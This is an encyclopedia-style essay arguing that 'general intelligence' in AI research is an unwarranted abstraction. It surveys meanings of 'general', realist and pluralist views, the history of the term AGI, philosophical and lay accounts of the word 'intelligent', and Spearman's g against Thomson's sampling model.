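# General intelligence as a concept in AI research, and the argument that it is an unwarranted abstraction

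## What AI researchers mean by general intelligence

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, general intelligence is the supposed single capacity or principle behind success on many different kinds of task. On this view, people have it and a machine could too. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is named after this idea, and several leading AI companies say they are trying to build it. Definitions of AGI differ, but most put it at about the human level.

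Many researchers hold that one principle, or a small handful, underlies all intelligence, and that finding it would explain the human mind and show how to build an artificial one. In *Five questions answered by Yoshua Bengio* (2017), written for a computational neuroscience conference, the deep-learning pioneer compared a compact account of the brain's computational principles to the laws of physics. He proposed that the same principles would let us build intelligent machines.

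Critics answer that this principle is an abstraction detached from how people use the word "intelligence". We call a chess move, a child's question and a dog's detour round a fence intelligent for different reasons, so the three need not share a single ingredient. Nguyen (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that, unlike "mass" or "charge" in physics, "intelligence" in AI has a meaning that depends on context and changes with each new machine. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, add that the word expresses approval as well as describing. Any definition of general intelligence, even one that looks purely technical, therefore involves a judgment about which abilities are worth having.

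### Four meanings of "general"

Nguyen suggests that arguments about AI would go better if there were a separate word for each facet of intelligence. Separate words would also help with "general", which researchers use in at least four ways.

General intelligence most often means competence across many tasks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes this definition and rejects it, arguing that a definition limited to human cognitive abilities is not really general. OpenAI's charter instead describes systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must go into an average American home and make coffee, which Hassabis's wording would not require.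 Each choice of tasks gives a different definition of AGI. Breadth also comes in degrees, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a five-level scale from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that ends with the entire range of human cognitive tasks. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that defining general intelligence this way is attractive because researchers can list tasks and measure performance on them. But the list never ends, and a large enough collection of narrow programs could nearly satisfy the definition while lacking what its proponents wanted.

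Other researchers emphasize the ability to learn. A newborn can do almost none of the tasks on any list but will learn to do many of them, whereas a set of fixed programs might do them all and never learn another. François Chollet, who devised a well-known set of abstract puzzles for testing AI systems, defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in acquiring skills, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard the new tasks were. If one program needs a hundred games to reach a given strength at chess and another needs a hundred million, the first is more intelligent by this measure. In practice, researchers often combine learning with task performance. Morris and colleagues, whose 2023 classification of AGI is among the best known, count learning new skills among the tasks that a general system performs.

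Psychologists use "general" in a statistical sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even quite different ones, and he proposed a single hidden variable, *g* or "general intelligence", to explain this. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one such variable typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores. This general factor describes differences among test-takers, so if every member of a group had the same scores, there would be no correlations and no factor, however capable the members were. A strong general factor in a population therefore does not show that any member of it can do a wide range of things.

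The most ambitious meaning of general intelligence is universality. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as an ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", and their formal definition covers every environment a computer could simulate. No human is that general, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization* argues that nothing with finite resources could do well across so many environments. This universality is different from that of ordinary computers, though the two are easy to confuse. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that one machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, but somebody has to supply the program, so a laptop can be universal in Turing's sense without being intelligent in any of the senses above.

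### Realism and pluralism

Someone could accept all four meanings as useful and still ask whether there is one thing underneath them. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, give names to the opposing answers. *Intelligence realism* makes three claims:

- a single computational process constitutes intelligence in every system that has it;
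- science can discover that process;
- researchers can meaningfully rank systems by how closely they approximate it.

*Intelligence pluralists* deny each of these claims. They believe that intelligence consists of many processes with no common measure, and that nobody can understand these processes apart from the surroundings in which they developed. They also believe that ranking unlike systems by their "intelligence" is impossible or meaningless.

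Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the label "realism" combines the claim that intelligence is real with the claim that it is one thing. Someone could believe that a crow's memory for hidden food and a mathematician's insight are both real but deny that they are amounts of the same thing. Under these definitions, that person is a pluralist. Realism also doesn't require ranking every creature on a single scale, since different systems might be the best possible under different limits of time or memory. Few researchers explicitly take either position. Oldenburg and colleagues infer researchers' commitments from how they test AI systems and what dangers they expect from those systems. They treat the two positions as ends of a spectrum, with a middle ground for those who accept the diversity of intelligence and still look for common principles.

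The pluralists' best example is the desert ant, which keeps track of the distance and direction it has travelled to work out its way home. This method suits a landscape without features, but it would do badly in a forest, where obstacles break up the path and landmarks are plentiful. Pluralists conclude that the best way to navigate depends on the environment. A realist can reply that ants and people both approximately solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, and differ only in how they do it. Pluralists respond that "path planning" is the observer's description and that the ant has no such problem.

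Both replies have problems. Almost any two behaviours can be described as solving "the same problem" if the description is abstract enough, so the realist needs some reason to think that the description picks out a mechanism and not just a resemblance. The pluralist's problem is that if every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, then every species that has survived is intelligent. Oldenburg and colleagues accept that the word then stops distinguishing anything.

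### From the Dartmouth proposal to "AGI"

The proposal that gave the field its name took no side on whether intelligence is a single general ability. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month, ten-man study at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They based it on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. This conjecture concerns each feature separately, and the agenda likewise lists separate problems, including language, networks of artificial neurons, forming abstractions and the role of randomness in creative thought. The four proposers never defined intelligence, which Nguyen attributes to the practical need to raise money. In discussing self-improvement, they described what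 a "truly intelligent machine" would probably do, but did not explain what they meant by "truly".

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had spent twenty years writing programs that solved problems in ways they took to resemble human thought, used "general" more explicitly. Their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), proposed that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". A physical symbol system is a machine that stores physical patterns, combines them into larger expressions, and runs processes that create, change and destroy those expressions. Under this physical symbol system hypothesis, anything that shows general intelligence would prove on analysis to be a symbol system, and any large enough symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence. By "general" they meant the same scope as human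 action, where behaviour in any real situation serves the system's ends and adapts to the demands of the environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity".

Newell and Simon claimed that every intelligent system meets a structural requirement, and they insisted that this claim was empirical and could prove false. Their hypothesis can be read as realism, since it names one kind of mechanism behind all intelligent action. But in the same lecture they said "There is no 'intelligence principle'", and they compared the idea of such a principle to the old belief in a vital principle that makes things alive. Their model was the cell doctrine in biology. The discovery that all organisms consist of cells was immensely useful, but it does not make life a quantity that some organisms have more of than others.

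The phrase "artificial general intelligence" came later. Its first known use is in a paper on arms races, Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it to mean machines at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and usable in almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. They need not copy the brain's design or be conscious. Gubrud cared about whether they could replace people in running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. His definition does not depend on people and machines having a principle in common.

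The term spread through a separate coinage. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says he popularised the term in 2007. He liked the name's obvious link to "AI" and its connection with the *g* factor in psychology. Some of its appeal therefore came from a pattern in human test scores, though a machine can have wide abilities whether or not its scores follow that pattern. Goertzel also saw problems with the name. He called "general" problematic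 because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, and he said that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

The definition has not settled since. In March, Fortune (2026) called the term "stubbornly amorphous", at a time when companies with a combined value above $1 trillion said they were racing to build general intelligence.

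### One principle or many

Researchers who believe intelligence has an underlying principle disagree about what it is. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward), and three other researchers hypothesise in "Reward is enough" (2021) that maximising total reward may be enough to understand intelligence and its associated abilities, according to a summary in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says in an interview from the Poggio Lab at MIT that intelligence is prediction in any physical material, a property that runs unbroken from the first self-replicating molecules to today's language models. Ma, Tsao and Shum (2022), in *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence*, propose parsimony and self-consistency as the core of a framework that either machines or nature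 could implement.

These proposals might be compatible, since an agent that maximises reward presumably has to predict, and compact models presumably help it do so. But researchers agree much more that there is a principle than on what it is, and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* has some justification for calling definitions of this kind "aspirations".

Bengio's later version is more cautious than the comparison with physics suggests. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) call it a "fascinating hypothesis" that a few principles, "rather than an encyclopedic list of heuristics", could explain human and animal intelligence. They use "inductive biases" to mean built-in preferences that lead a learner to favour some explanations of its data over others, such as the assumption that an object remains the same object when it moves to another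 part of a picture. Any learner needs such preferences, and they say that no learning algorithm is completely general-purpose. Their principles would suit the world as humans deal with it, so the hypothesis is much narrower than universality over all computable problems.

The best-known dissent came from Marvin Minsky, one of the four men who signed the Dartmouth proposal. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he wrote that the trick to intelligence "is that there is no trick" and that its power comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". In his account, people accumulate many imperfect ways of reaching each kind of goal. When one fails, they switch to another, change strategy at a higher level, or fall back on an older method that used to work. They also remember how methods go wrong and suppress the ones likely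 to fail. Minsky argued that people can act sensibly in so many situations because very little depends on any one process. Singh, in *Examining the Society of Mind*, stresses that Minsky deliberately did not look for a universal method of inference, an all-purpose representation or a unifying mathematical theory.

Minsky's theory of how minds work could be mistaken. Even if he is right that grown minds use many different methods, a compact learning rule might have produced them all, and Bengio's hypothesis allows for that.

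### Why realism claims more

In 1955 Minsky signed the Dartmouth conjecture, which says that every feature of intelligence can be described in a way that a machine could follow. Thirty years later he denied that intelligence has a single principle. These positions are consistent, because each feature could need a different description. Realism makes the stronger claim that one description accounts for every feature. If intelligence is a single computational process, a machine could in principle run it, so realism implies that machines could be intelligent. But a machine that did everything people do would not settle whether realism is true. One could combine many separate descriptions and call the result a single program, but this would give up the idea's original appeal, since Bengio wanted something compact rather than a record of the brain "in all its encyclopedic detail".

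Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, put the gap into symbols. Let $f_M(t)$ be the score, between 0 and 1, that a model $M$ gets on a task $t$, and let $Q$ be the probability of meeting each task. The model's generality is then its expected score:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

This formula is silent about what goes on inside the model. Realism adds a hidden description of the model, a list of $k$ numbers written $I(M)$, together with a rule $g_t$ for each task that turns the description into a score:

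$$f_M(t) = g_t(I(M))$$

Dhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with engineers who each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One works to improve the robot's average performance over the three games. Another assumes there is an "athletic intelligence" from which skill at each game should follow. The first engineer can succeed whether or not athletic intelligence exists, so a researcher can pursue breadth without being a realist about general intelligence.

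They also say that no finite $I(M)$ could capture the conflicting demands of the three games, but three numbers would be enough, one for the robot's skill at each game, with $g_t$ selecting the relevant one. The same can be done for any finite list of tasks, so no result could refute the equation alone. It becomes testable when $k$ is small, so that a few numbers measured on some tasks predict how a system will do on untried ones. A realist has to show at least that such predictions succeed, and then that the numbers correspond to a real process inside the system. Showing that a machine can do many tasks doesn't establish either.

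## How people ordinarily use the word "intelligent"

Critics who complain that AI researchers have detached "intelligence" from its everyday use need to explain what that use is. The few philosophers who have tried disagree about whether the everyday word refers to anything general.

Hand (2007), in *The concept of intelligence*, separates the ordinary sense of a word, which competent speakers learn as children, from technical senses, which theorists introduce on purpose. He tests whether a definition captures the ordinary sense by checking whether it turns sensible remarks into nonsense. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests test. If English speakers meant that, a parent who said that IQ tests fail to measure intelligence would be contradicting herself, and she isn't. Cyril Burt's definition, "innate, general, cognitive ability", similarly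 contradicts the common opinion that upbringing has some effect on how intelligent people are. Hand doesn't blame psychologists for this, since they were adapting the word to their theories, not trying to describe ordinary English.

### Ryle on acting intelligently

Most later discussion goes back to *The Concept of Mind* (Ryle, 1949), which attacks a theory Ryle called the "intellectualist legend". According to this theory, an action is intelligent because private reasoning comes before it, as when a chef recites a recipe in his head and then cooks. Ryle replied that a person can also think about a recipe intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act needed intelligent thinking before it, that thinking would need more intelligent thinking before it, and so on, so nobody could ever start.

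Ryle thought that intelligence lies in how a person does something. A clown who trips on purpose, at the right moment and without hurting himself, makes much the same movements as a clumsy man. The audience admires the clown's skill in tripping, and Ryle saw no need to assume a second, hidden performance in his head. Words such as "sensible", "witty", "cunning" and "careful" likewise describe how people do things. Ryle called the ability they describe "knowing how" and distinguished it from knowing facts, since a well-informed person can still be silly.

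If intelligence lies in how people do particular things, there should be as many kinds of intelligence as there are things to do. Ryle wrote that a boxer's "cleverness at boxing is decided in the light of how he fights", and that surgeons, poets and salesmen have their own standards. Twenty-five years later he called "How intelligent is he?" an "over-generic question", and said that an ingenious punster might be a silly driver. Hand takes this to mean that acting intelligently is acting competently in some activity.

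Ryle required more than competence. A good clock keeps time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks perfectly, but we don't call them intelligent. We credit the people who made the clock and trained the seal. To count as intelligent, an agent has to apply standards to its own performance by catching and correcting mistakes, building on what worked and learning from other people's examples. Ryle contrasted someone walking along a pavement out of habit with a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in a high wind, who makes tests and keeps any new trick that works. He wrote of the mountaineer's kind of performance, "The agent is still learning." This requirement excludes the clock, but a machine that corrected and improved its own performance might meet it.

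### Intelligent at what?

Hand's main objection to equating intelligence with competence is that people use the two words differently in conversation. If somebody describes a colleague as competent, it makes sense to ask what she is competent at, but if they describe her as intelligent, asking "intelligent at what?" sounds like a misunderstanding. Competence is relative to a role, such as chef or boxer, whereas intelligence is attributed to someone as a person.

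Intelligence and competence can occur separately. A pupil who masters long division after years of patient coaching is competent at it, but this is not a sign of intelligence. A child in her first week of calculus may show remarkable intelligence before she can do any of it properly. If being intelligent meant having a competence, being stupid would mean lacking it, and everyone who had never learned chess would be stupid at it, which is not how people use the word.

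Gingell (2007) replied to Hand in a paper also titled *The concept of intelligence*, denying that Ryle ever analysed intelligence as competence. Ryle's examples of the clock and the seal support Gingell, although Ryle also wrote that in ordinary life we care more about people's "competences" than about the truths they know. Hand's point about conversation still counts against any account that ties intelligence to particular activities, as two later philosophers' accounts do.

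Christopher Winch argued in 1990 that there is no "single mental property of intelligence", and that "intelligent" is usually short for "intelligent F", where F is some activity, as in "an intelligent footballer". Hand replies that this phrase doesn't mean "a good footballer". It can mean a footballer who is also an intelligent person, just as "a bald footballer" means one who is also bald, or a footballer whose general intelligence shows in his play, as another's aggression might. Gingell thinks Hand has left out the obvious case of a player who is intelligent on the pitch and not much good at anything else. People who follow football do use the phrase this way, so English probably allows "intelligent" to describe either a person in general or their ability in one activity.

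In 2002, John White tried to keep Ryle's approach by distinguishing three senses of the word: an inborn capacity to acquire abilities, a learned ability in some area, and the successful use of that ability on a given occasion. On this account, stupidity is an occasional failure, through tiredness or panic, to use know-how that one has, and White accepted that talk of "stupid people" is therefore "logically awry". Hand thinks this refutes White's theory, because people talk that way all the time and are understood. He also observes that everyone has the inborn capacity, so the word in that sense can't express the ordinary thought that Dawn is intelligent and Tim is not. Hand's view describes English better, though White could still be right that the ordinary usage is confused.

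### Aptitude and competence

Hand proposes that intelligence is an aptitude. An aptitude is the ease with which someone acquires competences, and a competence is a level of achievement, such as being able to play the piano well on demand. An aptitude often shows long before someone can do anything well. People without an aptitude for the piano may still become competent, but they will find it harder. Some aptitudes cover a whole group of activities. Musical people quickly pick up one instrument after another, and sporty people do the same with games.

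Hand analyses intelligence as a general aptitude of this kind for "theory-intensive activities". He uses "theory" for anything people construct to plan and justify what they do or to explain what happens, including strategies, rules, excuses, stories and proofs. Most activities involve some theorising, but academic subjects, games of strategy and some professions depend on it, and an intelligent person learns these easily.

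If Hand is right, a single examination can't show how intelligent someone is, because it measures what they can do and not how hard it was to learn. He concludes that the "one thing 'intelligence tests' cannot possibly measure is intelligence". This conclusion is too strong, because two pupils who had the same lessons but got different scores probably did differ in how easily they learned. A tester could also teach everyone something new and time them. But the tester does need to know something about the learner's history, which Chollet's definition of intelligence for machines also requires.

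Gingell grants that people sometimes call someone intelligent without having an activity in mind. But he argues that the only evidence for such a remark is how well the person does particular things, such as converse, play football or do philosophy, and he concludes that the activity-specific use is basic. This doesn't follow, because the only evidence that someone is generous is particular gifts and favours, yet people don't ordinarily think of generosity as a set of separate skills at giving.

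Gingell's objection about theorising is stronger. An intelligent conversationalist has no theory of conversation, and some people are bad at theorising about an activity they do well. Hand could reply that a good talker produces plenty of stories and explanations, which Hand counts as theories. But if theories include so much, it is hard to find an intelligent activity that the definition excludes, and "theory-intensive" explains less about what intelligence is.

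Hand also admits that his concept might apply to nobody, because people could have separate aptitudes for mathematics, chess and medicine with no general aptitude behind them. He argues that it does apply to some people by appealing to the common experience of school, where some pupils learn every theoretical subject easily. Others are quick at history and hopeless at mathematics, and Hand accepts that they have no natural place on a scale from high to low intelligence. On his analysis, an AI system that was superb at some theoretical tasks and weak at others would have no natural place on that scale either, so there might be no good answer to how intelligent it is.

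### What people say when researchers ask them

Philosophers who describe how words are used rely mostly on their own sense of how English is used, while psychologists have asked other people. Sternberg (1980) reported three experiments in *People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, which he published with Conway, Ketron and Bernstein in 1981. They asked people in a college library, at a supermarket and at a railway station to list behaviours typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. Experts on intelligence and members of the public then rated the behaviours, and the public group also took an IQ test. In the last experiment, laypeople read descriptions of fictitious people and judged how intelligent each one was.

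*Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (Sternberg, 1985) reports that laypeople's ratings of intelligence fell into three groups: practical problem-solving (such as reasoning logically), verbal ability (such as conversing well) and social competence (such as admitting mistakes). Experts' ratings formed similar groups. People who described themselves as closer to an ideally intelligent person also tended to score higher on an IQ test. The public's and the experts' ideas of intelligence therefore at least partly overlapped, although IQ tests don't measure whether someone admits mistakes.

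Sternberg and his colleagues found these groups by factor analysis, the kind of statistical method that also yields the general factor in test scores. Here it shows which behaviours people rate alike, but not whether people who have one of the abilities tend to have the others.

For the 1985 paper, 30 residents of New Haven, Connecticut, rated 156 behaviours from 1 to 9 for how typical they were of an ideally intelligent person. The average ratings were very consistent between halves of the group, with a reliability of 0.93 out of a possible 1, but averages can agree closely even when individuals don't. The sample was also small and came from one university town, and Sternberg warns that the consensus is limited to one culture.

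This evidence gives some support to both Ryle and Hand. People could describe an intelligent person without asking "at what?", as Hand would expect, but they also had distinct ideas of academic and everyday intelligence. Sternberg favours Ulric Neisser's suggestion that people count as intelligent to the extent that they resemble an imagined ideal. Two people can resemble it in different respects, one by arguing well and the other by being tactful. This fits the critics' view that the word needn't stand for one quality that all intelligent people share, just as Wittgenstein noticed that the things we call "games" needn't have one feature in common.

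Asking people for a definition produces different results. In *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory* (2023), Coane, Cipollini and colleagues asked people recruited online "what does being intelligent mean to you?" According to a later paper, *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings*, participants often mentioned knowledge, though they rarely mentioned intelligence when they defined knowing. Ryle insisted that being intelligent is different from being well informed. He may still be right about how people use the word, because the survey collected definitions, and people can use a word correctly but define it badly. He compared them to people who know their way around their own parish but couldn't draw a map of it. All these studies asked about people, so they don't show what the same speakers would say about a machine.

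### The nearest words in other languages

People outside the United States often have a different ideal of intelligence. *Street Smarts* (Curry, 2021) reviews research from several cultures. Among the Chewa of Zambia, the closest concept centres on obedience and cooperation. The Luo of Kenya have separate words for intelligence based on knowledge, respect, practice and initiative.

*On Human Intelligence* reports that Yang and Sternberg (1997) found five factors behind people's ideas of intelligence in Taiwan. One was a general cognitive ability much like the general factor. The others were understanding other people, understanding oneself, intellectual self-assertion and intellectual self-effacement. Chen (1994) had found only three factors in Chinese conceptions: verbal reasoning, non-verbal reasoning and rote memory. These results differ so much that no single list should be treated as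 what a whole culture thinks. Older traditions also influenced these ideas. According to *Human abilities*, Confucian thinkers associated intelligence with benevolence and doing what is right, and Taoists associated it with humility and self-knowledge.

Curry gives most weight to a study from Usenge, in Kenya, where Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested children's knowledge of herbal medicines. More than 95 per cent of the children there have illnesses caused by parasites, and they use the remedies on themselves and others. Children who knew more about the remedies tended to do worse on a vocabulary test in English, the language of their schooling. Many families saw little value in formal schooling, and Curry suggests that a neighbour might take a girl's constant reading as a sign that she was a bit dull.

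Curry concludes from such cases that calling someone intelligent means saying they are comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that the speaker thinks worth solving. An uncle in Usenge may call a child intelligent while an American teacher calls the same child unintelligent, and Curry thinks neither is wrong.

The Chewa word is hard to fit into Curry's definition, since obeying someone isn't obviously a way of solving a problem. Perhaps the word doesn't really mean "intelligent", or perhaps the definition is too narrow. Researchers have to decide which foreign words to translate as "intelligence" before they can compare cultures, and the looser the translations they accept, the more variety they will find.

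### A general word for comparing people

In everyday English, people call a person as a whole intelligent and expect that intelligence to show in many activities. This partly supports the researchers who speak of general intelligence, because they didn't invent the generality, but the everyday word doesn't describe what they want to build.

People ordinarily use "intelligent" to compare one person with another. Hand observes that we call some people highly intelligent and others not intelligent at all, and Curry agrees that calling someone smart ranks them above most of their peers. Yet someone nobody would call intelligent can hold a conversation, run a household and learn a new job, and a machine that did all of this would meet many definitions of AGI. When researchers speak of human-level intelligence, they mean something that nearly everyone has. This meaning is closer to the inborn capacity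 that White described, which Hand rejected as a meaning of the ordinary word.

Hand may have overlooked comparisons between species. Gatley (2025), in *Education without intelligence*, mentions the common belief that chimpanzees are more intelligent than cows. Someone who says that humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees is comparing the species, including people we wouldn't call clever. Researchers who talk about human-level machines can reasonably cite this use of the word.

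Blili-Hamelin and colleagues pointed out that the word also expresses approval. Gatley groups "intelligent" with "gifted" and "bright" as words of praise, and notes that teachers now frown on calling a pupil "stupid" or "thick". Gatley wants schools to drop "intelligent" as well, partly because teachers' prejudices influence which pupils they think are bright. If calling something intelligent is partly praise, two people can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it deserves to be called intelligent.

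If Hand is right that intelligence concerns ease of learning, impressive performance is weak evidence of it. We can infer intelligence from a child's quick progress because we know roughly what children of that age have already learned. A program may have played more games or processed more text than any person could in a lifetime, and we have no familiar standard for quick learning by a program.

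### How far IQ tests have shaped the word

A critic might answer that English speakers treat intelligence as general only because of IQ tests. Gingell suspects that ordinary speech is "haunted by the ghosts of those IQ tests" that dominated education for twenty years. Halsey wrote in *Intelligence and Ideology* that intelligence had become the accepted arbiter of educational opportunity for most of the British population. Gatley quotes Castles's claim that for most modern Americans "intelligence is IQ".

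People encounter tests early. Gatley, a former teacher in English schools, describes new pupils taking a computer test whose predicted grades then became their targets. One provider of such tests says 1,200 UK schools use its data.

However, the encyclopedia entry *Intelligence* points out that people were comparing each other's wits long before that, and it mentions the large everyday vocabulary for brilliance and stupidity. Curry adds that researchers have found some notion of intelligence in every culture they have studied, and argues that people adopted IQ scores for purposes they already had, as when a politician calls a rival a "low IQ individual". Castles's claim also can't be literally true of everyone, because many people doubt that IQ tests measure intelligence, and their doubt makes sense.

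None of this shows that the older vocabulary was general in Hand's sense. Many of the words on Ryle's list, such as "cunning", "prudent" and "witty", describe particular ways of being clever, and IQ tests may have encouraged people to combine these into one quantity. Comparing English from before and after the first tests would help to show whether they did.

Hand's appeal to memories of school has a related weakness, since schools sort their pupils into sets. Gatley says that in the UK, pupils in the top set for one subject are often in the top set for all of them. Someone who remembers "the brains" may be remembering a group that this sorting helped to create. But if people who learn one theoretical subject quickly also tend to learn the others quickly, wherever they study, then the everyday word describes a real pattern.

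## Whether one ability lies behind many test scores, in people and in AI models

In 1904, Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have since found this pattern in many populations and with many sets of tests. Hardly anyone disputes the pattern, but psychologists still disagree about its cause. AI researchers now face the same disagreement, because models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others.

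### Extracting a general factor

Suppose a psychologist gives a large group of people four tests: vocabulary, arithmetic, puzzles about shapes, and memory for digits. She then works out the correlation between each pair. A correlation of 1 would mean that a person's score on one test exactly predicts their score on the other, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it gives no such help. She gets these results:

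| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shapes | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Shapes | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digits | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Spearman explained tables like this by dividing every score into two parts. One part depends on *g*, a quantity that people have in different amounts and that every test draws on. The other part is specific to the test. If we put all the tests on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the score of person $i$ on test $j$ is

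$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the test's *loading*, which measures how strongly the test depends on *g*, and $e_{ij}$ is the specific part. Spearman assumed that the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to each other. Two tests can then correlate only through *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for shapes and 0.5 for digits reproduce the whole table. For example, the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

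A psychologist who has only the table can work backwards to the loadings. To find vocabulary's loading, she multiplies its correlations with arithmetic and with shapes, then divides by the correlation between arithmetic and shapes. The result, 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, is the square of the loading, so the loading is 0.8. Using shapes and digits instead gives 0.48 × 0.40 ÷ 0.30, which is also 0.64. Six positive correlations picked at random would usually give conflicting answers, so this agreement is evidence that a single factor fits. With actual scores the answers never agree perfectly, so researchers look for the loadings that fit best, then check whether adding a second factor would noticeably improve the fit.

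The square of a loading is the share of the variation in a test that *g* accounts for. In this example it ranges from 64 per cent for vocabulary to 25 per cent for digits, and averages 43.5 per cent. Many studies instead report the share captured by the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much variation as possible. This component also picks up some of what is specific to each test, and for the same table it captures about 57 per cent. Studies of AI models use both methods, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable.

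### The same table without a general ability

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, showed that correlations like these can arise without a general ability. In his model, the mind contains many small elements, and chance determines independently whether a person has a good or poor version of each. Every test draws on a random selection of these elements, and a person's score is the sum of the elements selected.

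Suppose there are 1,000 elements, and the vocabulary test uses 64 per cent of them, arithmetic 49 per cent, shapes 36 per cent and digits 25 per cent. Vocabulary then uses 640 elements and arithmetic uses 490. Since both selections are random, about 64 per cent of the arithmetic elements, or 314, will also be vocabulary elements. The correlation between two such sums is the number of elements they share divided by the square root of the product of their sizes. Here that is 314 ÷ √(640 × 490), or 314 ÷ 560, which is 0.56. For tests that use shares $p_j$ and $p_k$ of the elements, the expected correlation is

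$$r_{jk} = \frac{p_j\,p_k}{\sqrt{p_j\,p_k}} = \sqrt{p_j\,p_k}$$

The other five pairs give 0.48, 0.40, 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30, so Thomson's model produces exactly the same table as Spearman's. The digits test correlates weakly with the others because it draws little on *g* in Spearman's model, and because it uses few elements in Thomson's. Nobody could tell from the table alone which explanation is right.

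A defender of general intelligence could reply that people in Thomson's model still differ in how many good elements they have, and that this total deserves the name. The total would be real and useful to know, but it would only summarize the elements, much as a country's gross domestic product adds up transactions without causing them.

Two later theories also explain the correlations without a single ability. Van der Maas and colleagues proposed *mutualism* in 2006, arguing that separate abilities help each other grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds it easier to read, learns more from reading, and so understands more of what the arithmetic teacher says. The abilities become correlated even if they began with no common source. Kovacs and Conway's *process overlap theory* (2016) is closer to Spearman's view. They argue that each test requires several mental processes,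 and that most tests require a few of the same ones, such as controlling attention. Someone who has trouble with one of those shared processes will do badly on many tests, although no single process is intelligence itself.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute says such theories accept a "psychometric" *g*, which is a statistical summary of test scores, but deny a "psychological" *g* that causes those scores. Spearman took this cause to be a kind of mental energy, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen took it to be the speed or efficiency of the nervous system.

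Experiments could distinguish between the theories better than more correlations can. If one capacity contributes to every test score, improving it should raise all the scores, especially on tests that load most heavily on the general factor. If Thomson was right that each test draws on many separate elements, practice that improves a few elements should help only on the tests that use them. Such experiments are hard to do on people, because researchers can't make a copy of a person that differs in only one respect.

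### Boring, Gould and the argument from prediction

Edwin Boring's definition of intelligence as whatever the tests test seems to avoid this problem, but it leaves open which tests to include. It also protects the tests from criticism, because if intelligence is just what they measure, they can't measure it badly. Hand showed that the definition is hopeless as an account of the everyday word, but Boring offered it in 1923 only as a starting point. He thought psychologists could study test performance carefully before they knew what lay behind it, then extend the definition as they learned more. He regretted that they hadn't chosen a more technical word, since the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader.

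Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist, accused psychologists of *reification*, the mistake of treating a statistical summary as a thing in the head. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) he imagined a set of measurements taken over ten years: his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies. They all rise, so they correlate and one strong component summarises them, but nobody would conclude that they have a single cause.

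Gould also stressed that the same correlations can support different sets of factors. In the 1930s, Louis Thurstone had analysed test scores into several "primary" abilities, with no general factor. However, these abilities correlate with one another, so a general factor can reappear when they are analysed in turn. John Carroll's large 1993 survey of earlier studies arranged abilities in levels, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. The choice of factors is partly a matter of convenience, but it does not change the correlations.

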